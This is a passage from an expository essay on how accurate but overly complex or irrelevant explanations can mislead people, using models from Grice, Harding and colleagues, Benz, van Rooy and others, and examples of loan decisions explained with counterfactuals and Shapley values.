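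Chioveanu uses a related model, in which experts find the lowest price and confused consumers do not. Suppose two firms sell the same fund for fees of €12 and €20, and confused consumers pick one at random, so they pay €16 on average. If half of consumers are confused, the average fee across all consumers is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 16 = €14. If complexity raises the confused share to 80 per cent, the average rises to €15.20, even though both firms have stated their fees accurately.

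If a consumer would have chosen at random anyway, a price list she cannot follow leaves her no worse off, so it does not mislead her by the decision test. But when many consumers are like her, firms can charge more than they could if everyone compared prices. The harm comes from how sellers respond to the confusion, which an analysis of one explanation given to one person can easily miss.

Carlin finds that firms tend to add more complexity as competition increases, so more competition may not solve the problem. A likely reason is that a firm with many rivals is less often the cheapest, so it has more to gain from customers who cannot tell which firm is cheapest.

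Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, describe a force in the opposite direction. People often consider only the options that are easiest to compare. If enough of them do this, a firm that quotes its price in an unusual format loses their business, and a common format becomes a sign of good value. These consumers get much of the protection of a sceptical buyer without thinking about the seller's motives. This habit would not help Alice, who has only one answer from one bank and no others in a common format to compare it with.

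### Innocent complexity

Complexity is justified when no simpler explanation would have been accurate for this explainee, or when the extra detail is useful to her. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* acknowledges that managers sometimes make a disclosure more complex to give investors more precise information. Chioveanu notes that price complexity can look like a harmless by-product of complex products. Price and product complexity often vary together, which makes them hard to tell apart in data from real markets, according to Beckett's *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (2024).

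This helps explainers who have something to hide. In the earlier example, where products are worth 10 or 0, if a quarter of the good ones are too complicated for a simple report, a sceptical buyer who fails to understand a report can no longer be sure that the product is worthless. For every 100 bad products with complex reports there are 25 good ones, so she values it at 10 × 25/125 = 2. The seller of a worthless product gets 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The seller of a good but complicated product gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, little more than half what it is worth.

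The buyer pays 5 on average for products worth 5 on average, so the honest sellers of complicated products bear the cost of the deception. This changes if she misjudges how common those sellers are. If she thinks every good product needs a complex report, she will value a product at 5 when she cannot understand its report, as the naive buyer did. A seller can therefore profit from persuading her that his whole field is difficult.

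Franaszek extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model to explainees who have a limited ability to process information and are uncertain about complexity. In this model, some explainers can manipulate how informative their message is. An explainee may benefit from hiding how competent she is, because an explainer who knew exactly how much she could follow could make his message slightly too complex for her.

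An honest explainer may simplify a complex subject by leaving things out, which carries its own risk. In an example from Harding and colleagues, a man asks who drank his milk, and his roommates, Charlie and Dana, both did. He gets 1 for confronting exactly the right people and 0 if he confronts only one of them. If the speaker names only Charlie and the man takes the answer literally, he thinks it equally likely that Charlie acted alone or with Dana. He is then indifferent between confronting Charlie and confronting both, so his average payoff is 0.5. The full answer would give him 1, but the speaker will still give the short one if the penalty for the full answer is more than 0.5 higher.

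It is hard to imagine two names being too complex to mention, but the causes of a medical diagnosis more realistically could be. If a speaker does leave out Dana's name for this reason, a trusting listener may infer that Dana took nothing. Harding and colleagues point out in another example that the listener should not draw such an inference if he knows that the fuller answer would have been too complex to give. He is therefore at risk mainly when the subject is more complex than he realises.

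An investigator who can directly examine what is being explained can check whether a complex explanation was necessary by looking for a shorter one that is just as accurate and that the explainee could have understood. The bank in Watson and Floridi's example has a rule with only two conditions, so a regulator who had seen it would not believe that a forty-page answer was necessary. Alice has not seen the rule and knows that many real lending models are complicated, so she might believe it.

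## Accurate statements that are irrelevant to the explainee's decision

An answer can be short, clear and true, and still have little to do with what the explainee must decide. Such an answer can still do harm, as when the bank's answer about money persuaded a trusting Alice not to sue. This may seem surprising, because an explainee could ignore an irrelevant answer, and Good's theorem says that she does not expect to lose by listening if it takes no time or effort.

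Irrelevant facts can do harm by taking up time or attention, as most of the forty loan clauses did. The one short sentence Alice heard when she asked about her refusal misled her for a different reason. People usually assume that a speaker thought a statement worth saying, and they work out what would have made it so.

### The assumption of relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice made this assumption part of his theory of conversation. He thought that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, and that they expect each other to be truthful, clear, sufficiently informative and relevant. In his best-known example, a motorist says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the motorist infers that it is, because otherwise the reply wouldn't help him. Grice compared this to baking, where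 someone mixing a cake does not expect her helper to hand her a good book, or even an oven cloth.

The inference is usually right, and conversation would be very slow without it, but it also lets the passer-by mislead the motorist. If he knows that the garage has closed for the night, his reply is true but sends the motorist to a locked door. Or suppose Alice asks whether race affects the bank's decisions and the clerk replies, "We look at income." *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, points out that a questioner may hear a devious answer as if it began with "No, but".

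It is harder to say which unstated facts a listener should infer. Grice's rule was to be relevant, and he admitted that this wording "conceals a number of problems" (quoted in van Rooy, *Relevance of Communicative acts*). Benz describes one of them in *On Relevance Scale Approaches*. The motorist might reason that if the garage were closed, that would be relevant and the passer-by would have mentioned it, so the garage must be open. But it would also be relevant if the garage were open, so by the same argument it must be closed. To choose between these conclusions, the motorist has to consider what he is trying to do and what a helpful person would tell him.

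### A model of the trusting explainee

Harding and colleagues build both considerations into their four-step model. The listener chooses between options whose rewards depend on the true situation.

1. A literal listener updates on the content of a message and works out the expected reward of each option. The probability that he chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × expected reward). If β is 0 he chooses at random, and if β is very large he almost always takes the option that looks best.
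2. A helpful speaker knows the true situation. For each message, she calculates the average reward that the literal listener would get after hearing it. She then gives the message with the highest average, less any penalty for complexity.
3. A trusting explainee hears the message and asks when such a speaker would have chosen it. His credence in each situation is proportional to his prior credence multiplied by the probability that she would give this message in that situation.
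4. The goodness of the message is the trusting explainee's average reward after hearing it, minus his average reward with no explanation. Both averages use the true situation.

The last step is the decision test. Harding and colleagues point out that when an explanation has negative goodness, the speaker would have done better to give no explanation.

### The thatched roof

In the main example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. A man nearby is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, so he asks a neighbour why the house caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them mattered. He considers four possibilities equally likely, and assumes that whatever is true of the burnt house is true of his own.

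| What causes such fires | Reward for replacing the roof | Reward for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| thatch alone | 0 | −1 |
| drought alone | 0 | 1 |
| thatch and drought together (the truth) | 0 | −1 |
| either thatch or drought | 0 | −1 |

"Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, but only the first is relevant to the listener's decision about his roof. They are still equally informative to a literal listener, because each rules out one false possibility and raises his credence in the truth from one quarter to one third.

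Suppose β is 1 and the speaker always gives the most useful message. With no explanation, keeping the roof has an expected reward of (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = −0.5, so the chance that he replaces it is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. The other figures follow in the same way.

| Explanation | Chance that a literal explainee replaces the roof | Chance that a trusting one does | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
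| "because of the thatch" | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| "because of the drought" | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.35 |

Harding and colleagues do not state these figures, which are calculated from the payoff table in their paper. They use the example to show that equally informative messages can differ in usefulness.

The drought answer slightly misleads even the literal explainee, whose chance of making the right decision falls by four percentage points. Thatch and drought are competing explanations of the same fire, so evidence for drought is some evidence against thatch, and his credence that thatch plays a part drops from 75 to 67 per cent. A fact that is irrelevant to the decision can therefore still change the explainee's beliefs about a relevant one.

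The trusting explainee infers much more. He reasons that a helpful neighbour would have mentioned the thatch if it had played any part. She mentioned only the drought, so he wrongly becomes certain that drought alone causes such fires. He then has only a 27 per cent chance of replacing his roof.

This result depends on how sure he is that she would have mentioned the thatch. Suppose he thinks she always tells the truth but only sometimes names the thatch when both factors are causes.

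| How often he thinks she would name the thatch | His credence that thatch plays no part | Chance that he replaces the roof | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 33% | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| half the time | 50% | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| nine times in ten | 83% | 0.34 | −0.28 |
| always | 100% | 0.27 | −0.35 |

A man who always chooses the option that looks better to him would replace his roof if he heard nothing. After hearing about the drought, he would keep it if he thought she would name the thatch more than half the time, and his payoff would fall from 0 to −1. An irrelevant answer from her can harm him more when he believes she is more helpful.

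### Who would give the irrelevant answer?

The speaker in the model would never give this answer, because she is fully informed, knows what the explainee has to decide and wants him to do well. When such a speaker tells a trusting explainee that the drought caused the fire, his inference is correct. He is misled only when the speaker doesn't meet all of these conditions, for example because she doesn't know that thatch burns easily, or because she sells thatch and wants him to buy it.

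The neighbour may also have misunderstood why he is asking. Harding and colleagues give him a second possible decision, whether to move to an area without droughts. Moving has a utility of 0, and staying has a utility of 1 if thatch is the only cause of such fires and −1 otherwise. This decision mirrors the first, so the drought answer now has a goodness of 0.11. If the neighbour thinks he is planning to move, she will mention the drought. If he assumes she is thinking about his roof, her well-meant answer harms him as much as a thatch salesman's deliberately misleading one would. If she thinks the two decisions are equally likely, both answers are equally useful on average, and he should learn much less from her choice.

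A passage by the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson shows how easily an accurate but irrelevant explanation could mislead. After a fatal road accident, a doctor might give the cause of death as a haemorrhage, a barrister as negligent driving, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake, and a town planner as tall shrubs at the corner. All four answers could be true, and each suits a different listener. A jury that heard only about the brake might infer that the driver had done nothing wrong.

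Harding and colleagues suggest that a speaker with no particular decision in mind names whatever would best help the listener change the outcome. In their "manipulation game", the listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the share of circumstances in which changing it would change whether there is a fire. Suppose there is a drought 80 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of houses are thatched.

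| What causes such fires | Score for changing the roof | Score for changing the drought |
|---|---|---|
| thatch and drought together | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| either thatch or drought | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If a fire needs both drought and thatch, a helpful speaker names the thatch, which is rarer. If either is enough, she names the drought. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people choose causes this way. A trusting listener who hears "because of the drought" would therefore conclude that a drought can start a fire without thatch. In the example this is false, even though the drought was a cause.

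Needless detail can mislead in a similar way. In another example from Harding and colleagues, a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. A man who wants to show off the pigeon has to decide which targets to buy. He asks why it pecked, and a friend says, "because it is scarlet". The answer is true, but he infers that other shades of red would not work, since otherwise his friend would have said "red". Harding and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is incorrect. With their payoffs, and assuming he always takes the option that looks best to him, he would have had a one in four chance of buying the right set of targets by guessing, but has no chance after hearing this answer.

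### Measuring relevance by usefulness

To avoid irrelevant answers, an explainer needs a way to measure relevance. The linguist Van Rooy (also spelled van Rooij) proposes measuring it by how useful a statement is to the person who has to decide. *Relevance of Communicative acts* uses a measure from statistics, the value of sample information. This is the gain from changing the choice, as judged by the listener's new beliefs, and it has the same formula as the repaired score for Watson and Floridi's game. *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* (Van Rooy, 2003) uses a different measure, utility value, which is the expected utility of the listener's new choice minus the expected utility that her old choice had before she heard the statement. Bad news can therefore have a negative utility value. Over all the possible answers to a question, the two measures have the same average, as in the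 patient's example.

These measures explain some ordinary judgments about answers. A person who asks where someone lives may need only the city, or may need the district. If both answers would lead her to the same choice, van Rooy prefers the less specific one because it takes less effort to process. A tourist who asks where she can buy an Italian newspaper is satisfied with "at the station", even if the palace sells them too. She doesn't infer that the palace has none, because she didn't need to know whether it did. A trusting explainee should therefore draw a conclusion from an omission only if the missing fact would have changed her decision, as it would have when the bank left out race.

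### When the most relevant truth misleads

Benz argues that an expert who always gives the most relevant true answer can still mislead. His example is abstract, but its numbers could describe a broken boiler. The fault is in the wiring or the thermostat (probability 4/14 each), or it is a stuck valve or a leak (3/14 each). The owner must call an electrician for the first two and a plumber for the last two. Her payoff is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. An expert has inspected the boiler and ruled out the thermostat and the leak, so he thinks the electrician is the right choice with probability 4/7.

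| What the expert says | Her credence that she needs an electrician | Whom she calls | Value of sample information | Utility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57% | electrician | 0 | 0 |
| "it isn't the thermostat" | 40% | plumber | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| "it isn't a leak" | 73% | electrician | 0 | 0.16 |
| "it isn't the thermostat or a leak" | 57% | electrician | 0 | 0 |

"It isn't the thermostat" has the highest value of sample information because it is the only statement that changes her decision. But given what the expert knows, the change lowers her chance of calling the right person from 57 to 43 per cent. She would have kept her original decision if she had heard the full truth.

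An expert who maximised utility value would say "it isn't a leak", which would not harm the inquirer's decision but would make her overconfident. In other cases, maximising utility value has worse results. Benz notes that the expert would have to raise the inquirer's expectations as much as possible, which leads to the good-news problem described earlier.

Benz also claims a more general result, that no suitable measure of relevance can avoid misleading answers. He requires a suitable measure to meet three conditions:

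- Two answers are equally relevant if they give every option the same expected utility.
- An answer that makes the old best choice inferior is more relevant than silence.
- A more specific answer is never less relevant than a vaguer one.

The boiler example shows that these conditions are inconsistent. Each option has the same expected utility after the expert's full answer as after silence, so the full answer must be just as relevant as silence. "It isn't the thermostat" is more specific than silence and less specific than the full answer, so by the third condition it must be equally relevant. But it changes her best choice, so by the second condition it must be more relevant than silence. The proof therefore shows that no measure can meet all three conditions, whether or not it selects misleading answers.

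A measure that ranked true answers only by how specific they are would not mislead a literal listener in this setting, because the expert would always tell her everything he knew. But it would violate the first condition, and the expert would often tell her far more than she could use. The example still shows that the value of sample information, a standard measure, can select a misleading answer, though the general claim is less certain.

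The difficulty arises because these measures judge a statement by the listener's beliefs, even though the expert knows more than she does. Benz uses Grice's cake example to argue that a helper who is more competent than the cook, and knows exactly what she will do with each ingredient, has no reason to choose ingredients based on her expectations. Benz proposes that the expert predict what the owner would do after each true answer and choose an answer that leads to the best action given what he knows. In this case, the expert could say nothing or tell the owner everything he has ruled out. The helpful speaker in the roof example reasons in the same way.

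Benz calls an answer misleading if it leads to an action that, given what the expert knows, is worse than the best one available. This definition, under which silence can mislead, is closer to Sobel's standard than to one that compares an answer with hearing nothing. The boiler answer about the thermostat is misleading by either standard.

His listener also has a better way to interpret answers than the argument that implied the garage was both open and closed. She works out what she would do if she took the answer literally, then infers that this is the right thing to do. If the motorist would walk to the garage on hearing that it exists, he can infer that it is open, because an expert who knew it was closed would not have sent him there.

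All this assumes that the expert wants what is best for the listener. For debates, van Rooy uses a statement's argumentative force, which is how much it raises the probability of the conclusion the speaker wants the listener to accept. The bank wants Alice to believe that race does not count. If Alice takes the bank's answer about money literally, her credence in this rises from 25 to 50 per cent, so the answer's force is 0.25. "Because of your race" would lower her credence to 0, for a force of −0.25. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* similarly distinguishes relevance to the speaker's goals from relevance to the listener's. The answer about money is highly relevant to the bank's goals.

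### Combining truthfulness and relevance

Usefulness alone is not enough even when the two sides' interests agree, because a false statement can be useful. Harding and colleagues' formula for the speaker does not require her to tell the truth. In the roof example the most useful message is true in every situation, but in other cases it may be false.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game called a signaling bandit that separates the two aims. The speaker knows what certain features are worth, and the listener has to choose among options that have some of those features. Suppose a visitor is choosing between a spotted berry and a plain one, neither of them green. Spots are worth 1 and green skin is worth 2. If the speaker says "Green is worth 2", the visitor learns something true about berries in general,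 but it doesn't help him choose. Hearing "Spots are worth 1" would raise his chance of picking the better berry from 50 to 73 per cent, if β is 1 and he would otherwise choose at random.

However, saying "spots are worth 2" would raise it to 88 per cent, so a speaker who cared only about the listener's choice would exaggerate. A speaker who cared only about the listener's general beliefs might talk about green berries that the listener can't see. In simulations, Sumers and colleagues find that speakers who consider the listener's actions say things that are relevant to his choice but sometimes not literally true.

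In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues propose a model of a speaker who values both truthfulness, defined as the benefit to the listener's beliefs, and relevance, defined as the benefit to the listener's actions. They argue that a long dispute over which of these two Gricean maxims matters more arose because earlier models considered only one of them. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness* (2024), Liu, Sumers and colleagues applied psychological models of this trade-off to large language models and found that training on human preferences improved both honesty and helpfulness.

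An explainer who can say only true things can't exaggerate, but she still has to weigh general knowledge against the decision at hand. If she cares a lot about general knowledge, she may tell the visitor about green skin because that is the larger fact. He is worse off if he assumes she was thinking only of his choice, because he may then conclude that spots are worth nothing. Both people are trying to cooperate, but they have different ideas of what a helpful answer should do.

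### Persuasion by association

An irrelevant truth might also persuade people who draw no inference from the speaker's choice of what to say. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, give the example of a shampoo whose slogan was "We put silk in the bottle." The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman conceded during the campaign that silk doesn't really do anything for hair.

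A Bayesian buyer would not react to this slogan. In the model, her reaction to a message is how much it changes her probability that the product has some attribute, multiplied by how much that attribute adds to the product's quality. If she had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the shampoo contained silk, the slogan raises that probability by 0.9, but silk adds nothing to the shampoo's quality, so her reaction is 0.

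Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that people instead think coarsely, grouping similar situations together and using the same rule to interpret messages in all of them. "Silky" is good news about hair, and people group shampoo with hair, so they treat silk as good news about shampoo. Mullainathan and colleagues call this transference. Suppose silkiness adds 4 to the quality of hair, and a coarse thinker gives hair and shampoo equal weight when she forms her rule. She then values silk in shampoo at 2, and the slogan raises her opinion of the product by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

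Advertisers can also influence how people categorize something. Mullainathan and colleagues call this framing. The car rental firm Avis told customers, "We are number two. We try harder." Many of them already knew that Avis was smaller than its rival Hertz, so they learned little from the slogan. But it encouraged them to think of Avis as an underdog instead of a loser, which made its smaller market share seem like a good sign.

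As evidence that people use categories in this way, they cite an experiment in which participants estimated the average temperature on various days of the year. Participants tended to underestimate the difference between two days in the same month and overestimate it between two days in neighbouring months.

The bank's answer could also mislead Alice by association. People have heard of many loan refusals in which finances were the only reason. When Alice hears "because of your finances", she may group her refusal with these and stop thinking about race. She would end up with the same false belief as a trusting explainee, without asking why the bank chose those words.

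### Telling inference from association

Evidence that people respond to a useless attribute does not show why they respond. A shampoo buyer might reason that the makers would not have added silk unless it helped. Mullainathan and colleagues acknowledge that their model of transference is mathematically similar to one in which a rational listener is unsure what situation she is in. They reject that interpretation for the shampoo because they do not think buyers are unsure whether silk helps. They add that framing has no natural counterpart in the earlier models.

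The two accounts do make different predictions if one changes the speaker's reasons while leaving the words alone, or the reverse.

| Change | If the listener infers from the speaker's choice | If the listener relies on association |
|---|---|---|
| a computer picks the statement at random from a list of true ones, and the listener knows this | she draws no conclusion about what the speaker thought useful | the statement is about as persuasive as before |
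| the speaker admits that the attribute is useless | the effect disappears if she believes him | some of the effect may remain |
| the speaker mentions an equally useless attribute with no pleasant associations | the effect is about the same | the effect is much weaker |
| the speaker drops a fact that she would want to know | she becomes suspicious | she may not notice |

The third test works only if people initially think the two attributes are equally likely to be useful. Someone who reacts more strongly to silk than to an unfamiliar chemical may have guessed that silk is more likely to help. The first test seems the cleanest, because it removes the speaker's choice without changing the words.

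The last test connects with the unravelling argument. In an earlier version of the paper, Mullainathan and colleagues note that in their model a persuader can omit useful information without the audience assuming the worst. A sceptical explainee would treat the omission as bad news and a trusting one as a sign that the fact did not matter, but a coarse thinker draws neither conclusion.

The same version says that useless messages are particularly persuasive in "low involvement situations", where people have little reason to think hard. This describes buying shampoo better than being refused a loan. Alice asked the bank a question and has a lawsuit to consider, so she probably thinks carefully about its reply. If so, her mistake seems more likely to come from inference, and the shampoo buyer's from association, although the two processes could reinforce each other.

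## Choosing among accurate explanations when interests conflict

Alice's bank had two accurate answers to choose from, but many real lenders would have far more. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of opaque model to German Credit, a public dataset that describes borrowers by 20 features. For every borrower, they found more than 100 changes that would have reversed the model's prediction. Each change could complete the sentence "you would have got the loan if..." accurately.

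Engineers debugging their own model may find a long list of accurate explanations useful. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context because everyone involved wants the same thing. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who may contest the decision is in an adversarial context, and it can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

A long list of accurate explanations also makes an omission less informative, even if the bank chooses fairly. Suppose 5 of 100 accurate explanations mention race if race counts, and none do otherwise. If the bank picks one explanation at random and that explanation doesn't mention race, Alice's credence that race counts should fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. If the bank picks four and none mentions race, her credence should fall to 45 per cent.

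The bank can also influence which explanations are true by choosing its model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The two models gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their Shapley values could differ widely even when their predictions matched. On a breast cancer dataset, the linear model had many counterfactual explanations that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one that is easier to defend.

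### How much candour it takes to deter Alice

We can extend Watson and Floridi's calculation by giving the bank a motive. As before, Alice starts out considering race and wealth equally likely to be the cause. Suing is worth 5 if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, so she sues if her credence in the race hypothesis is above 1/6.

Suppose a candid bank says "finances" in 90 per cent of cases where wealth was the cause and in 10 per cent where race was. This matches the published figures, in which the wealth explanation leaves Alice 90 per cent confident that wealth was the cause. She thinks her bank is candid with probability t, and that otherwise it says "finances" whatever the cause. After hearing "finances", her credence in the race hypothesis is

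(0.1t + 1 − t) ÷ [(0.1t + 1 − t) + (0.9t + 1 − t)] = (1 − 0.9t) ÷ (2 − t)

| Probability that the bank is candid | Her credence in the race hypothesis | Expected utility of suing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 14% | −0.17 |
| 1 | 10% | −0.40 |

The answer deters her only if t is above about 0.91. If she thought a candid bank would always mention race when it was the cause and always say "finances" when it was not, the threshold would be 0.8.

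The applicant is hard to deter because she has much more to gain from a justified lawsuit than to lose from an unjustified one. If she stood to gain 1 or lose 1, she would be indifferent about suing at even odds, and slight trust in the bank would deter her. The bank can most easily deter applicants who were barely willing to sue.

Trusting the bank does her no harm on average if she correctly estimates how many banks are candid. If she thinks 95 per cent are candid and is right, listening raises her expected payoff from 2 to 2.09. If she thinks 95 per cent are candid but only half are, her expected payoff falls to 1.1 because she drops too many good cases.

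### Rules that force the bank to answer

Alice might do better if she could question the bank. Asher and colleagues study what she could find out from a bank that wants to hide its bias. They call a set of counterfactual explanations fair and adequate if it resolves the puzzle that made her ask and reveals every prejudicial factor that affected her. In their own loan example, the bank would have to say that the applicant would have got the loan on her existing salary if she had been white. The requirement also covers combinations of features that stand in for race.

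A complete list of counterfactuals would meet this standard, but it could be too long for anyone to understand and might contain many exceptions. Asher and colleagues give the example of someone who would get a loan if she earned €100,000, but not if she also had a conviction for serious financial fraud. If a court then overturned the conviction and she received a medal, she would get the loan after all.

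They therefore set up a game in which the applicant asks questions and the bank, which alone knows how the model behaves, must answer accurately. The questions she is allowed to ask determine how quickly she can find a fair and adequate explanation.

| What the applicant may do | How the bank must respond | Effort in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ask for another explanation | describe any change it hasn't described yet | grows exponentially |
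| also ask about a particular change | say what the model would have decided | no method is known to be always fast |
| also claim that certain facts should have been enough | correct or complete her claim | grows in proportion to the number of explanations she needs |

Under the first rule, the bank can leave the change in race until last. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them. With 30 features and up to five changes, there are 174,436.

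The second rule lets her ask directly about race if she suspects it played a part. But if she doesn't know where to look, she may have to search through many small changes. Asher and colleagues show that this search is as hard as any problem in a class called polynomial local search, where each step is quick but there may be very many steps.

Under the third rule, if she says that her salary should have been enough, the bank must tell her that she would also have had to be white. She doesn't need to suspect beforehand that race mattered, whereas in Watson and Floridi's game she would.

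The third rule works well largely because it requires the bank to cooperate. If a larger savings balance would also have got her the loan, the bank could complete her claim by mentioning the balance, which would be true but would still hide its bias. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which factors count as prejudicial and make the bank disclose them. They must also set the limit on how many of her features an explanation may change, since a strict limit could exclude a combination of features that stands in for race.

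### Testing the decisions directly

Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic about explanations a bank gives after a decision. They argue that people learn to trust an explainer by repeatedly dealing with him and testing what he says. A refused applicant may get only one explanation and have no way to test it, so the bank has little incentive to be helpful.

An independent examiner who can run the model could test the bank's explanations. But Bordt and colleagues argue that she doesn't need them, because she could test its decisions for discrimination using cases she chooses. Even with the code and training data, she could not tell which of many plausible explanations was correct. They conclude that in adversarial contexts such explanations of individual decisions are "either trivial or harmful". One harm is that an explanation can make an arbitrary decision look objective.

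The case that the bank has too much choice is strong, but the conclusion drawn from it seems too broad. A counterfactual explanation can be true even if a hundred others are also true. Alice can't run the model, so an explanation is not redundant for her, and an examiner may be able to use it to decide which tests to run first.

The law has since moved towards requiring explanations. When Bordt and colleagues were writing, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and it was unclear whether existing data protection law gave people a right to an explanation. The final Act, adopted in 2024, gives that right to people affected by certain high-risk systems. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer whom a phone company had refused on credit grounds, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law also requires an explanation of automated decisions. The court said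 that providing a complex formula was not enough, but that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 explanations of this kind for each borrower.

An examiner may also have too little time to test everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who must decide whether to grant a request when two facts matter and she can check only one. Suppose an inspector wants to approve a bank only if its model ignores race and doesn't use postcodes as a substitute for it. If the bank chooses which requirement she tests, a bank that meets only one of them will be approved. If she chooses at random, she has a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

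She cannot improve on this for both kinds of offender without rejecting some innocent banks. An offender can say whatever an innocent bank would say to get approved, and it will be approved whenever she runs the test it can pass. So if innocent banks are always approved, the approval chances of the two kinds of offender must add up to at least 100 per cent. But she does much better by choosing the test herself than by letting the bank choose.

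### Explanations that oversell a change

So far Alice has been deciding whether to sue, but many applicants want to know what to change before they apply again. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (earlier titled *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*), Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) examine how an explanation can lead these applicants to make changes that are not worthwhile.

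In one of their examples, an insurer gives a driver a risk score equal to the square of some feature x. Her x is 5, so her score is 25, and she wants a lower one. The insurer gives her a straight-line approximation instead of the formula. The line has the correct value and slope at x = 5, and it predicts that her score will fall by 10 for each unit she lowers x. Each of the first three units costs her 9, and going further costs much more, so she lowers x to 2.

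| | According to the line | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| fall in her score | 30 | 21 |
| cost of the change | 27 | 27 |
| net gain | 3 | −6 |

The line is almost exactly right for small changes, but it exaggerates the benefit of large ones. She would have done best to lower x by only half a unit, for a net gain of 0.25.

Vo and colleagues derive a condition that an approximation f must meet if it is never to harm people who act on it in this way. If g is the true model and a is the person's current position, then for every x that would really lower her score,

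f(a) − f(x) ≤ g(a) − g(x)

The approximation must never overstate the benefit of a change. If it does, acting on it would leave the person worse off under some possible set of costs. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the approximation might predict a lower score for a change that actually raises it.

They also simulated 100 people with different costs who responded to explanations of a curved scoring function. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model near the case being explained, led 95 per cent of them to reduce their own utility. A Taylor expansion, which gives a curved approximation, did the same to 49 per cent. These figures come from a single artificial function with one feature, so they show that the problem can be serious, but not how common it is.

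Vo and colleagues recommend instead suggesting a specific change and stating the score it would bring. A driver who knows her own costs can then work out whether the change is worth making. If she either follows the advice or does nothing, it can't leave her worse off than doing nothing. They also prove that recommendations can produce any harmless responses that other explanations could, provided people with the same recorded features react alike to the same explanation.

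Harmless advice can still favour the insurer. If the insurer recommends lowering x from 5 to 4.1, the driver's score falls by 8.19 at a cost of 8.10. She accepts for a net gain of 0.09, although a smaller change could have gained her 0.25. In their simulations, Vo and colleagues choose recommendations to make the decision-maker's predictions more accurate.

The guarantee also covers only the decision about what to change. A recommendation such as "You would get the loan if you earned €100,000" accurately describes what a raise would achieve, but it may still lead the applicant to drop a good discrimination case.

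### Credit for irrelevant features

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that correctly calculated Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a decision. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. This problem would remain even if Shapley values left the bank less choice by giving every feature a number.

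In Watson and Floridi's bank example, the four kinds of applicant are again equally common. A wealthy Black applicant gets a loan. Her wealth alone guarantees this, so her race is irrelevant.

| Order in which the analyst reveals her features | Effect of wealth on her chance of a loan | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| wealth first | 75% to 100%, or +25 | 0 |
| race first | 50% to 100%, or +50 | 75% to 50%, or −25 |
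| average (the Shapley value) | +37.5 | −12.5 |

Race gets −12.5 points even though a white applicant with the same wealth would have received the same decision. Someone who takes this score to mean that the applicant's race counted against her will be misled.

A defender can reply that the number instead measures how the expected decision changes as the analyst learns more about the applicant. At this bank, learning only that an applicant is Black does lower her expected chance of a loan. For a regulator, −12.5 is a useful clue that the bank considers race. The reply seems right, but it requires the explainee to know what the number measures.

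Shapley values can attribute part of a decision to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a bank lends to everyone in postcode A and nobody in postcode B. Half of its applicants live in each, and 80 per cent of those in A are white, compared with 20 per cent in B. Alice is Black and lives in B. If the analyst reveals her race first, her chance of living in A, and so of getting a loan, falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If the analyst reveals her postcode first, her chance of a loan falls to zero and her race then changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives −15 points for race and −35 for postcode.

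Another version of Shapley values ignores the correlation between features when calculating the effect of revealing one. It gives 0 for race and −50 for postcode. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) defends this version, arguing that the analyst wants to know what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. This version correctly shows that the program does not use race, while the other shows that the program's decisions are correlated with race. A bank would prefer to publish this version because it gives race a value of 0.

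Even the sign of a Shapley value can depend on the comparison group. Vo and colleagues give the example of a score equal to x₁ − x₂², where lower is better, and a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the population, its Shapley value for her is −3. If it ranges evenly from 2 to 8, the value is +12. In both cases raising x₂ would improve her score, so she can't use the sign to decide whether to raise or lower x₂.

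### Would a rival explainer help?

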